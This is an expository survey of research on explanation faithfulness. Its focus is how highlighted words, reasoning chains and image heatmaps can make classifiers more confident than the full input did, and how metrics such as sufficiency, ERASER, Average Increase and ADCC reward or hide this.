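# Explanations that make an AI model more confident than it was

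## What it means for an explanation to overshoot

An explanation of an AI model's answer is an account of what led the model to give it. It may consist of words highlighted in a document, a map of the important regions of an image, a subset of the model's internal components, a passage cited from a source, or a written chain of reasoning. Researchers want such explanations to be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. A common test is to give the explanation back to the model and check its new answer. If the answer and the confidence both stay about the same, the explanation has captured enough to account for the result. Sometimes the model gives the same answer with more confidence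 than it had originally. The explanation then overshoots, meaning that it supports the answer more strongly than the full evidence did.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to judge whether a patient has flu, and it starts by treating "flu" and "not flu" as equally likely. It then receives five findings. This table gives illustrative figures for how far each finding moves the model towards flu or away from it.

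| Finding | Change in log-odds of flu |
|---|---|
| High fever | +1.6 |
| Muscle aches | +0.9 |
| A relative with flu | +0.4 |
| Negative rapid test | −1.2 |
| Gradual onset of symptoms | −0.9 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of flu. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) builds a method of explanation on that property. In this method, the log-odds after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds beforehand plus the weight of evidence. If a fever doubles the odds of flu, its weight is log 2, or about 0.7. Even odds have a logarithm of zero, so if a model starts there, its final log-odds are the sum of the weights.

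Here the five weights sum to 0.8. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−0.8) converts that sum to a probability, so the model answers "flu" with 69% confidence. Suppose the explanation lists only the three findings in favour. Their weights sum to 2.9, which corresponds to 95%. The answer is still "flu", but the odds are now about 18 to 1 instead of about 2 to 1.

Everything in that explanation is true, and the model did use all three findings. The whole gap, 2.1 in log-odds, comes from the combined weight of the negative test and the gradual onset.

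Real models are less tidy than the example. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues can add up overlapping findings only by weighing each one given those before it. Fever and aches tend to come together, for instance, so the aches count for less once the fever is known. Some models in everyday use add up scores much as in the example. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) works with boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees and convert the total to a probability with the formula above. But each term in that sum belongs to a tree, and one tree may use several findings, so removing a single finding can change several terms at once.

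An overshoot can come from omitted counter-evidence, but it may also come from the unusual form of the shortened text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) note in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that deleting everything except the explanation often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences on which models behave irregularly. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model learned from. The rise in confidence alone does not show which cause produced it.

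### Definitions and signs

Five quantities are enough to describe the effect. They all concern the same answer, the one the model gave for the whole input.

- *Full-context confidence*, F, is the probability the model gives its answer when it has the whole input and no explanation. In the example, F = 0.69.
- *Explanation-only confidence*, E, is the probability the same model gives the same answer when it has only the explanation. In the example, E = 0.95.
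- *Overshoot* is E − F, when that difference is positive. In the example it is 0.26, or 26 percentage points.
- The *sufficiency score* is F − E. In the example it is −0.26.
- *Comprehensiveness* is F − R, where R is the model's confidence in the answer after someone removes the selected evidence and keeps the rest.

The formulas for the last two come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model needed the selected evidence, and higher is better. In the flu example it would be high, because without the three favourable findings only the negative test and the gradual onset remain. An explanation can therefore score very well on this measure and still overshoot.

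A lower sufficiency score counts as better, because a large positive score means that the explanation has left out something the answer depended on. A score of zero means that the explanation reproduces the model's confidence exactly. Scores can also be negative, which means that the explanation makes the model more confident than it was, and on the usual reading −0.26 counts as better than an exact match. Shanklin and colleagues set sufficiency beside PGU, a measure that alters the features outside the explanation's top-ranked set and instead penalises any resulting change in the model's output, whether up or down.

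The size of an overshoot also depends on how confident the model was to begin with. Suppose the full evidence in a second case sums to 4.0, for a confidence of 98.2%, and the explanation again omits counter-evidence worth 2.1. Explanation-only confidence is then 99.8%. The omission is as large as in the flu example, but the overshoot is under two percentage points because the model's confidence was already close to 100%. When a model is very confident, an explanation can therefore omit a lot of counter-evidence and still produce only a small overshoot.

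Whether an overshoot is a fault depends on how one reads the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a set of selected features is ambiguous, because it may mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to support it. If a reader only wants to know whether fever, aches and a sick relative are enough to make the model answer "flu", the three-item list is correct and the extra confidence does no harm. But a reader who takes the list as the reason for the model's original level of confidence will be wrong. This reading matters whenever people use explanations to decide how far to trust an answer.

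### Correctness, calibration and matching

Three questions about an answer are easy to confuse. The first is whether the answer is right. The second is whether the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with how often it is right. The third is whether the explanation reproduces the model's confidence, which can be called matching. Any combination of yes and no is possible.

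An overshooting explanation can support a true answer. Kamp and colleagues give an example from a collection of film reviews. Their model gave one review's correct label, "positive", a higher probability when it saw only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the full text. They suggest that the other words acted as noise and pulled the model away from the right label. (They tracked the probability of the correct label, so a rise counts as an overshoot whenever the model itself chose that label.) Conversely, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that explanations that score as insufficient on the model's output probabilities can improve its accuracy.

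Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence p are correct with probability p. If the flu model is calibrated, then among a hundred patients to whom it assigns 69%, about 69 have flu. Checking this requires many patients and someone who knows which of them have flu. *CALIBER* also points out that a model can look well calibrated by reporting its average accuracy on every question, even though this gives no hint as to which answers are wrong.

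Matching compares the model's confidence on the full input with its confidence on the explanation alone, so it requires only two runs of the model, needs no answer key, and can be checked for a single case. The flu model could be perfectly calibrated at 69% and still have an explanation that raises its confidence to 95%. Another model might be 95% confident on both the full input and the explanation alone but right only 70% of the time, in which case its explanation matches even though its confidence is badly calibrated. An explanation that overshoots can even land closer to the truth. If patients to whom the model assigns 69% have flu 95% of the time, the model is underconfident, and the three favourable findings alone happen to produce the better number. The explanation still misdescribes the model, because the negative test lowered the model's confidence and the explanation leaves it out.

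An explanation can preserve the model's answer without matching its confidence. Chagas and colleagues study abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the model's answer whatever values the other features take. They found that these explanations often guarantee much less confidence than the model had in the actual case, and they warn that users may come to think all justified predictions are equally reliable. This gap is the opposite of an overshoot, but it has the same cause, since testing only the answer does not constrain the confidence.

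*MetaFaith* (2025) makes a related comparison for the wording of answers. It examines "faithful calibration", which is whether the certainty a language model conveys in words fits the model's own uncertainty. Despite the name, this is closer to matching than to calibration. Without special instructions, models often gave highly decisive answers even when they were very uncertain.

### Replacing the input and adding to it

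In the cases so far, the explanation replaces the input. The model sees only the highlighted words instead of the whole document, or only the cited passages instead of their source. These excerpts contain nothing the model did not already have, so a rise in confidence can only come from removing the rest of the text, whether that was counter-evidence, distraction or the grammar that made the text readable.

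A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, works differently because it becomes part of the input. The natural comparison is between the model's confidence in the answer given the question alone and its confidence given both the question and the reasoning. The reasoning also contains something new. For example, a model asked how many ways ten chords can join twenty points on a circle without crossing may not be able to answer until it has recalled the relevant formula and done the division. Finlay and colleagues report that their model put its chance of solving this problem at 30% beforehand. After identifying the answer as a Catalan number and calculating it as 16,796, the model was 70% confident, and it was right.

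A model's extra confidence after reasoning may be justified if the reasoning was useful. One sign of this is that confidence rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, then tested it on trivia questions. Its average confidence rose by about 17 percentage points when the answer was right and about 3 when it was wrong. A 30-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training became less confident in both cases, by about 10 points when the answer was right and 36 when it was wrong. How well the change separates right answers from wrong ones matters more than its direction. These changes are not strictly overshoots, because the first number is the model's estimate that it will solve the question and the second is its confidence in the particular answer it reached.

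*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that reasoning can improve calibration. Models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, and calibration improved as the chain of thought unfolded. In one example, the model's confidence fell when it considered a rival answer and rose again when it rejected that answer. But a rise in confidence doesn't prove that the reasoning was useful. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that confidence can climb as the reasoning converges on an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

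The distinction also limits where the explanation-only test makes sense. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) discusses a multiple-choice question with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and an explanation that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. People write such remarks to complement a question. A model given only the remark and the options faces a different task, so its confidence is weak evidence of how well the remark explains the original answer. A sufficiency score computed without the question is therefore hard to interpret for explanations of this kind.

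### What the reader of an explanation cannot see

The gap matters most to someone who sees only the explanation. A second, hypothetical patient has the same fever, the same aches and a relative with flu, but no test result and no information about onset. The model's full-context confidence for this patient is 95%. The list of favourable findings is identical for both patients, so its reader cannot tell the 69% case from the 95% case. Knowing that such lists are one-sided helps only a little, because the reader still does not know how far to lower their estimate.

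Credit decisions put people in a similar position. US lenders that refuse an application must state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposed method for choosing those reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice lists grounds for refusal but omits any factors in the applicant's favour. An applicant who narrowly missed approval can receive the same reasons as one who fell far short.

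A well-written explanation can still overshoot. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's unsupported use of evidence. This can mislead the overseer, the person or AI system that decides whether to accept an answer. Suppose an overseer accepts answers that seem at least 90% likely and weighs the listed findings as the model does. The overseer would accept the flu diagnosis at 95%, although the model's own confidence was below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, about 31 in every 100 such diagnoses are wrong, while the overseer expects about five.

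## Highlighted words that persuade a text classifier more than the whole document

A text classifier assigns a passage to one of a few categories, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The usual explanation of its answer is a highlight, a subset of the passage's words that supposedly accounts for the choice. Explanation-only confidence is easy to measure here because a researcher can delete the other words and run the classifier again.

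### How ERASER scores highlighted words

The ERASER benchmark contains seven datasets in which people have marked the text that supports the correct answer. They include film reviews, claims to check against Wikipedia and reports of clinical trials. A highlight may closely match these marks even if the model relied on other words, so DeYoung and colleagues added sufficiency and comprehensiveness as tests of the model's own behaviour.

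Many explanation methods assign a number to every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of producing a single highlight. ERASER therefore forms highlights from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, computes the sufficiency score for each and averages the results. This average can hide an overshoot. Suppose the classifier is 80% confident when given the full document, and 62%, 78%, 90% and 90% confident when given four highlights of increasing length. The sufficiency scores are +18, +2, −10 and −10 percentage points, which average zero even though two highlights overshoot by ten points.

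DeYoung and colleagues found negative comprehensiveness scores counter-intuitive, since they mean the model became more confident after the words that supposedly explained its prediction were removed. They didn't comment on negative sufficiency scores, although their own results contain several. LIME, which estimates each word's contribution by querying the model on altered copies of the text, had average sufficiency scores of −15.4 points on BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages), −7.9 on MultiRC (reading comprehension) and −12.8 on Evidence Inference (clinical trials). DeYoung and colleagues concluded that LIME did particularly well on faithfulness. On BoolQ and MultiRC, it had the best sufficiency score of any method they tried, but both scores were negative, so the model was on average more confident with only the highlighted words than with the whole document.

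Ranking the methods by distance from zero would not have been reliable either, because the score closest to zero on BoolQ, +0.5 points, came from words chosen at random, without reference to the model.

### A search for the most persuasive words

Two years later, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, spelled out what the score rewards. Under sufficiency, they wrote, the best explanation is the set of features that gives the highest confidence in the original prediction. This follows from the formula. Full-context confidence is fixed for a given input, so the only way to lower F − E is to raise E, and the score keeps improving after E has passed F. (Their formal objective prints "arg max" where a minimum belongs, but their text and results treat lower scores as better.)

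If the score defines the best explanation, a computer can search for that explanation directly. The most successful method tested, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random selections of the permitted size. It changes each selection by swapping a kept token for a hidden one, and swaps again if it has already tried the result. It then runs the model on the new selection and adopts it only if the score improves. The search stops after 1,000 runs of the model, 100 for each starting point. A setting inside the network makes the model ignore the hidden tokens, and the other tokens keep their original positions.

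The models were copies of BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies on each of six datasets, using a different random seed each time, and explained 500 test examples per dataset. They searched separately for the best 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the four scores. The search could not hide the question or claim to be judged in examples that had one. They trained a second group of models on inputs with words removed. The table gives the search's average sufficiency scores for both groups, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

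| Dataset | Task | Average document length (tokens) | Ordinary training | Training with words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 482 | −20.76 ± 3.77 | −20.33 ± 2.65 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer about a passage is true | 315 | −10.17 ± 1.43 | −9.77 ± 1.49 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 279 | −2.04 ± 0.62 | −3.66 ± 0.82 |
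| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 24 | −1.65 ± 1.07 | +14.16 ± 1.38 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no question about a passage | 120 | −1.17 ± 0.47 | −3.52 ± 0.88 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film comment is positive or negative | 11 | −0.91 ± 0.51 | +2.68 ± 0.85 |

On all six datasets, the search found words that made the ordinarily trained models more confident than the whole document did. On Evidence Inference, the models were about 21 points more confident with at most half of the document than with all of it. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, their average confidence with the whole document must have been below about 79%. The best of the ten models answered only 59% of the questions correctly. If its average confidence was also about 59%, a 21-point increase would have raised it to about 80%, even though about two in five of its answers were wrong.

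The overshoot grew as the search became more thorough. With a quarter of the budget, the same method reached −16.18 on Evidence Inference and −5.20 on MultiRC. LIME, which does not optimise the score directly, reached −16.07 and −5.20. On SNLI, LIME fell 20 points short, while the search overshot slightly.

Longer documents give a search far more selections to choose from. There are 276 ways to keep two tokens out of 24, but about 10^40 ways to keep 24 out of 480. On SST-2 the texts were short enough for Hase and colleagues to check every possible selection. The true optimum was also −0.91, which means that even the most persuasive selections raised confidence by less than a point on average. This may be partly because the models were already very confident, which left little room for an increase.

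A search of this kind does not always produce an overshoot on average. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) searched for the ranking of words with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their classifier judged the sentiment of sentences averaging 19 words. The average sufficiency score was +2.0 points, compared with +3.3 for LIME, and they found no strong evidence that the search was exploiting quirks of the model. However, their score averages over every highlight length from no words to the whole sentence, which makes 20 measurements for a 19-word sentence. A shortfall of 40 points on the empty input would alone add 2.0 points to the average, so some of the longer highlights may still have overshot.

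### What a negative score implies about the missing text

Taken at face value, a negative score means that the omitted text as a whole lowered the model's confidence. Some of that text may have supported the answer if the rest outweighed it.

Suppose a trial report says that a drug reduced pain after one week but that the difference had disappeared by week twelve. A model that reads the whole report answers yes, with 60% confidence, when asked whether the drug reduced pain. If it sees only the sentence about week one, its confidence rises to 85%. The missing sentence about week twelve is counter-evidence that a reader would want to know about. But the same rise could occur if the missing text were a long passage on blood pressure that distracted the model. The sufficiency score would be −25 points in both cases.

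The model could also produce the same score by reacting oddly to the shortened text, and the score would then be weak evidence of how it processed the original document.

### Whether deleted words merely confuse the model

There is good evidence that models can be confident about fragments for no sensible reason. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In one example, a model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and a question asking what he had spent John Jacob Astor's money on. It answered correctly with 78% confidence. When the question was reduced to the word "did", it gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

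The deleted words made the question answerable, so they were not counter-evidence. People's scores on such questions fell from about 81 to 32 out of 100 after the same reductions. Feng and colleagues attributed the model's behavior to overconfidence when inputs are unlike the training data. However, average confidence rose on only one of their three tasks, which consisted of questions about images, and fell slightly on the other two.

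A deliberate trick shows how far a model's behaviour on fragments can depart from its behaviour on documents. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to recognise inputs made up only of highlighted words. Whole documents still went to the original classifier, but any input that the detector recognised as a highlight got 100% confidence. On BoolQ, highlights from one standard method went from matching the classifier's confidence on average to overshooting it by 25 points. The classifier's answers to whole documents, and the explanations of those answers, stayed the same. (Their paper reverses the sign of the score, so that higher is better.)

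Without the trick, most of the tested highlights left the model less confident than the full text did. On MultiRC, randomly chosen words left it 39 points less confident. Removing words can therefore raise or lower confidence, and a search for the highest confidence will find whichever fragments raise it.

Hase and colleagues trained models on text with missing words so that such inputs would no longer be unusual for them. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens remained visible. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. In separate tests on SNLI, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more robust to missing words.

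If unfamiliar gaps had caused all of the overshoots, this training should have removed them. It did on SNLI, where the score moved from −1.65 to +14.16, and on SST-2. The scores barely moved on Evidence Inference and MultiRC, and the average overshoot grew on FEVER and BoolQ. SNLI and SST-2, the only datasets whose scores changed sign, have the shortest texts. They are also the only two in which the search could hide any word, since the other four include a question or claim that always stayed visible. Either difference might explain the pattern.

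The SNLI result makes sense if the new models learned to make less confident predictions from fragments. A couple of words from two sentences are rarely enough to tell how the sentences are related. A model trained on many such fragments with their correct labels can learn this, but an ordinary model has never had to. On Evidence Inference, a few phrases from a trial report may be enough to answer the question, while the rest of the report may give reasons for doubt.

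### What a retrained model can show

Hase and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this comparison. If the shortened inputs had been familiar, they write, "we would be talking about a different model". Hsia and colleagues also object to retraining because the new model is no longer the one that needed explaining. The score of −20.33 therefore cannot show why the original models scored −20.76. Confusion could have caused the original overshoot and counter-evidence the later one, and their similar size could be a coincidence.

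The experiment shows that even a model accustomed to missing words can be much more confident when given only the highlighted words than when given the whole document. Low starting confidence does not explain the whole effect. Hase and colleagues also measured the retrained models' gap in log-odds, which, unlike probability, have no upper limit. The gap was 1.44 on Evidence Inference, which multiplies the odds of the answer by about four, and 0.63 on MultiRC, which nearly doubles them.

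The selections found by the search may still be unusual inputs for the retrained models, because those models were trained on random selections and the search picks out exceptional ones. Training on the searched selections themselves could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. Hase and colleagues tried this only to a limited extent, and the scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models. The result also depends on the model. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained in the same way, the FEVER score was −0.40 ± 0.63, which is indistinguishable from zero.

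The omitted text probably explains much of the overshoot on Evidence Inference and MultiRC, while confusion is the more likely cause on SNLI. A more direct test would keep the original model unchanged and restore the omitted sentences one at a time to find which ones lower its confidence. Restoring whole sentences would also make the input less unusual.

### Highlights drawn by people

A search that aims for high confidence may, unsurprisingly, find words that make the model more confident than the whole document does. People who mark the evidence in a text can't see the model's confidence, so their highlights are a useful comparison. Carton, Rathore and Tan made this comparison in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa.

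Their version of sufficiency cannot detect an overshoot. They define it as 1 − max(0, F − E), so higher is better and 1 is the maximum. If the highlight gives less confidence than the full text, the score falls below 1. If it gives more, F − E is negative, the formula replaces it with zero, and the score is 1. The earlier flu example, with F = 0.69 and E = 0.95, would therefore get the same perfect score as an exact match. They acknowledge in an appendix that this clipping "erases negative probability differences", but say it keeps scores between 0 and 1 and simplifies the mathematics.

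They also report that clipping makes little practical difference. Without clipping, each highlight that overshoots would score above 1 by the size of its overshoot, so the difference between the clipped and unclipped averages is the average overshoot, counting every other highlight as zero. If that difference is small, human highlights cannot have overshot much on average, although they may have overshot by a lot on a few examples.

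The same paper shows that a good sufficiency score may have little to do with the highlight. One dataset consists of comments that either do or do not contain a personal attack. For harmless comments people often marked nothing, and the model already predicted "no attack" when given an empty input. In one such case the empty highlight scored 0.971 out of 1. The proposed remedy is to measure each highlight against an empty one:

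normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

S is the score of the highlight and S₀ is the score of an empty input. An empty highlight now scores zero, however confident the model was without any text. But the calculation starts from clipped scores, so a highlight that makes the model more confident than the whole document does still counts as a perfect result.

### Reading the score as the influence of the remaining text

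In November 2025, Kamp and colleagues proposed a different reading of the sufficiency score. They renamed it "contextual impact", arguing that it measures how the text outside the highlight affects the prediction. The score is near zero when that text makes little difference, positive when it adds support for the prediction, and negative when it counts against it.

They reached this view after one of their predictions failed. They had reasoned that if a low score identified an informative highlight, models should learn easily from such highlights. To test this, they used human highlights from six datasets and four models of 110 to 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They trained each model three times per task with different random seeds. In one experiment the model learned to pick out the highlighted words, and in another it learned to attend to them while classifying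 the text.

Low scores did not predict success in either experiment. The average score was generally positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, even though the human highlights were the same for both. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the two models may handle missing connecting words differently, in which case the difference in scores would come from the deletion itself.

High scores tended to go with correct answers. In a task that involved recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, BERT trained with the highlights was right on 95% of the examples in the top tenth of scores and 33% of those in the bottom tenth. (The paper's text and appendix attribute the figures for the other three models differently, so only BERT's are clear.) Kamp and colleagues conclude that low scores indicate little about how informative a highlight is, and that extreme scores reflect how the highlight interacts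 with the surrounding text.

Part of the link with correctness arises because they track the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER tracks that of the label the model chose. They report that, in the argument task, BERT's answers were wrong whenever the score was below −0.50 and right whenever it was above +0.50. With only two labels, this must be true of the original model. A score below −0.50 is possible only if the model gave the correct label less than 50% on the full text, and so chose the other label. Under ERASER's definition, no score in a two-label task could be that low, because the chosen label always has at least 50% on the full text.

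It also means that a negative score is an overshoot only if the model was right. If the model was wrong, a negative score means the highlight moved it towards the correct label and away from its own answer. ModernBERT's negative average combines both cases, so it doesn't measure the average overshoot.

The new reading resolves the objection that the score treats an overshoot as better than an exact match. If the number measures the influence of the remaining text, −20 is no better than zero, and is a sign that something outside the highlight may have mattered. But the average can still hide large effects in opposite directions. If the surrounding text adds 20 points of confidence in half of the examples and removes 20 in the other half, the average impact is zero.

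Renaming the score also doesn't settle whether the meaning of the surrounding words or their absence caused the change. Kamp and colleagues found that deleting those words and masking them gave similar results, but both methods leave the model with a fragment. A method that searches for the lowest score will also keep choosing one-sided highlights under the new name unless its designers penalise confidence above the original level.

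## Image heatmaps scored by how often they raise confidence

With highlighted text, researchers wanted a low sufficiency score, and overshoots happened to produce one. Researchers studying image classifiers use a measure called Average Increase to judge heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. Average Increase counts overshoots directly, and a higher count is better.

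### How a class activation map works

Many of these heatmaps are class activation maps, or CAMs. They explain convolutional networks, which process a picture in layers, each with many channels. A channel is a coarse grid of numbers showing where the network detected some visual pattern, such as fur. For a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the last grids may be only 7 by 7.

To explain the answer "dog", a CAM method gives each channel a weight for its importance to "dog". It then adds up the weighted grids cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

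map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the grid of the first channel and w₁ is its weight. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the "dog" score responds to small changes in each cell of a channel and averages these responses. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average of the positive responses only. Score-CAM masks the picture with one channel at a time and gives more weight to channels that produce higher confidence.

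To test a map, a researcher enlarges it to the size of the picture, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the picture by it, pixel by pixel. A pixel stays the same where the map is 1, becomes half as bright where it is 0.5, and turns black where it is 0. The network then classifies the masked picture, and its confidence in the original answer is called the explanation-only confidence.

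### Average Drop and Average Increase

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) introduced two measures based on this test. Let y be the network's confidence on the full picture and o its confidence on the masked one (F and E in the earlier notation).

- *Average Drop* is the average of max(0, y − o)/y over all pictures. Lower is better.
- *Average Increase* is the percentage of pictures for which o is greater than y. Higher is better.

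Four invented pictures show how the two work together.

| Picture | y | o | Drop | Does confidence rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.60 | 25% | No |
| Teapot | 0.60 | 0.57 | 5% | No |
| Snail | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0% | Yes |
| Tricycle | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0% | Yes |

Average Drop is 7.5% and Average Increase is 50%. The tricycle's 54-point overshoot counts the same as the snail's 5-point one. If a better map reproduced the network's confidence exactly on those two pictures, Average Drop would still be 7.5%, because the formula clips overshoots to zero, whereas a two-sided penalty would count them as errors. Average Increase would fall from 50% to zero, so the better map would score worse.

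Which method scores best can also depend on the measure. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a network called VGG-16 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on both measures, with an Average Increase of 17.05% against 13.42%. On a second collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ had the lower Average Drop, but Grad-CAM had the higher Average Increase, 21.43% against 18.96%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues took both sets of results as support for Grad-CAM++.

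### The distracting-background defence

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued that a rise in confidence should count in a map's favour because masking must sometimes cause one, "especially when the context is distracting". *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) repeats the argument almost word for word.

A heatmap can reasonably raise a network's confidence when a photograph shows a dog beside a cat. The network gives each category a raw score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If "dog" scores 4, "cat" scores 3 and everything else is negligible, the probability of "dog" is e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 73%. A good map for "dog" darkens the cat. If the score for "cat" then falls to 0 and the score for "dog" stays the same, the probability of "dog" rises to e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98%.

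This is a fair claim about the object. The part of the picture showing the dog is strong evidence for "dog", and the cat was lowering the probability. But the claim holds only if the darkened area contained something that counted against "dog" and the darkening itself did not cause the rise.

The heatmap doesn't explain what the network did with the whole photograph, because it leaves out the cat, which kept the network's confidence down to 73%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ to show features that increase a category's score, not features that suppress it, so it has the same bias as the list of favourable flu findings.

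Evidence against an answer can also come from the object itself, and it would be odd to call that evidence a distraction. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues show in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that a feature can raise a category's raw score and still lower its probability. If a dog's fur adds 1 to the score for "dog" and 2 to the score for "wolf", it makes "wolf" more likely relative to "dog".

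Zheng and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that Shap-CAM could "more accurately reveal the decision-making process" of the network. On 2,000 ImageNet pictures, it had an Average Increase of 31.8%, against 30.6% for Score-CAM, and a somewhat lower Average Drop. But the difference in Average Increase means that confidence rose on 24 more pictures with Shap-CAM, and such rises cannot show what determined the network's confidence on the full pictures.

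If the defence is correct and backgrounds usually distract the network, its confidence should often rise when it sees only the object. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Opti-CAM* with VGG-16, using the boxes people had drawn around objects in ImageNet.

| What the network saw | Average Drop | Average Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Only the box around the object | 67.2% | 9.2% |
| Only the area outside the box | 44.0% | 16.3% |

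Confidence rose more often when the object was missing than when the background was. Ordinary photographs don't have missing rectangles, so removing them may have lowered confidence in both conditions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that backgrounds mostly interfere with classification. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. Many ImageNet categories appear only against particular backgrounds, such as birds against trees, so a network can learn to use the trees as evidence.

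### Fake-CAM

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed that a map can score well on both measures without explaining anything. Their Fake-CAM does not depend on the network's answer. It gives every channel the same weight everywhere except in the top-left corner, where the weight is zero. The resulting map is 1 everywhere outside that corner, so the masked picture is almost identical to the original.

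They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. These are the scores for two of the six networks they used.

| Method | Average Drop, VGG-16 | Average Drop, ResNet-50 | Average Increase, VGG-16 | Average Increase, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42% | 32.99% | 5.92% | 24.27% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88% | 12.82% | 20.10% | 40.63% |
| Score-CAM | 26.13% | 8.61% | 24.75% | 46.00% |
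| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 0.38% | 45.51% | 47.54% |

The Average Drop is low because hardly anything is missing from the picture. The high Average Increase is probably due to chance, since blacking out a corner is about as likely to raise the confidence slightly as to lower it. Any rise counts, however small, so a map that does almost nothing can be expected to score nearly 50%.

Fake-CAM beat the real methods in all but two of Poppi and colleagues' comparisons, though they write that it won on both measures for every network. Score-CAM had a higher Average Increase on ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and on ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%). The criticism still holds, because a useless map should not score close to a real method.

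They proposed a combined score, Average DCC or ADCC, with three parts:

- *Coherency* is the correlation between the map of the original picture and a new map of the masked picture, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- *Complexity* is how much of the picture the map highlights, from 0 to 1.
- *Average Drop* is the measure described above, written as a fraction.

ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

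ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any one part is bad. Fake-CAM highlights nearly everything, so its complexity is close to 1 and its ADCC is 0.01 out of 100. Score-CAM on ResNet-50 has a coherency of 0.981, a complexity of 0.421 and an Average Drop of 0.086, which gives an ADCC of 78.

ADCC neither rewards nor penalizes an overshoot, because it leaves out Average Increase, and its Average Drop term still clips the overshoot to zero.

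The combined score also has a loophole. Domeniconi and colleagues built HalfCAM, a map set to 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. It dims the whole picture evenly, so its complexity is only about 0.5. With perfect coherency and no drop in confidence, such a map would have an ADCC of 75. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, HalfCAM scored comparably to real methods.

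### Rewarding the size of the rise

Zhang and colleagues kept the two older measures but added a third, Average Gain, to expose maps like Fake-CAM. *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) gives the formula as the average of max(0, o − y)/(1 − y). For each picture, this is the rise in confidence after masking as a share of the largest rise possible, with any fall counted as zero. For the four invented pictures, the gains are 0%, 0%, 10% and 90%, so Average Gain is 25%.

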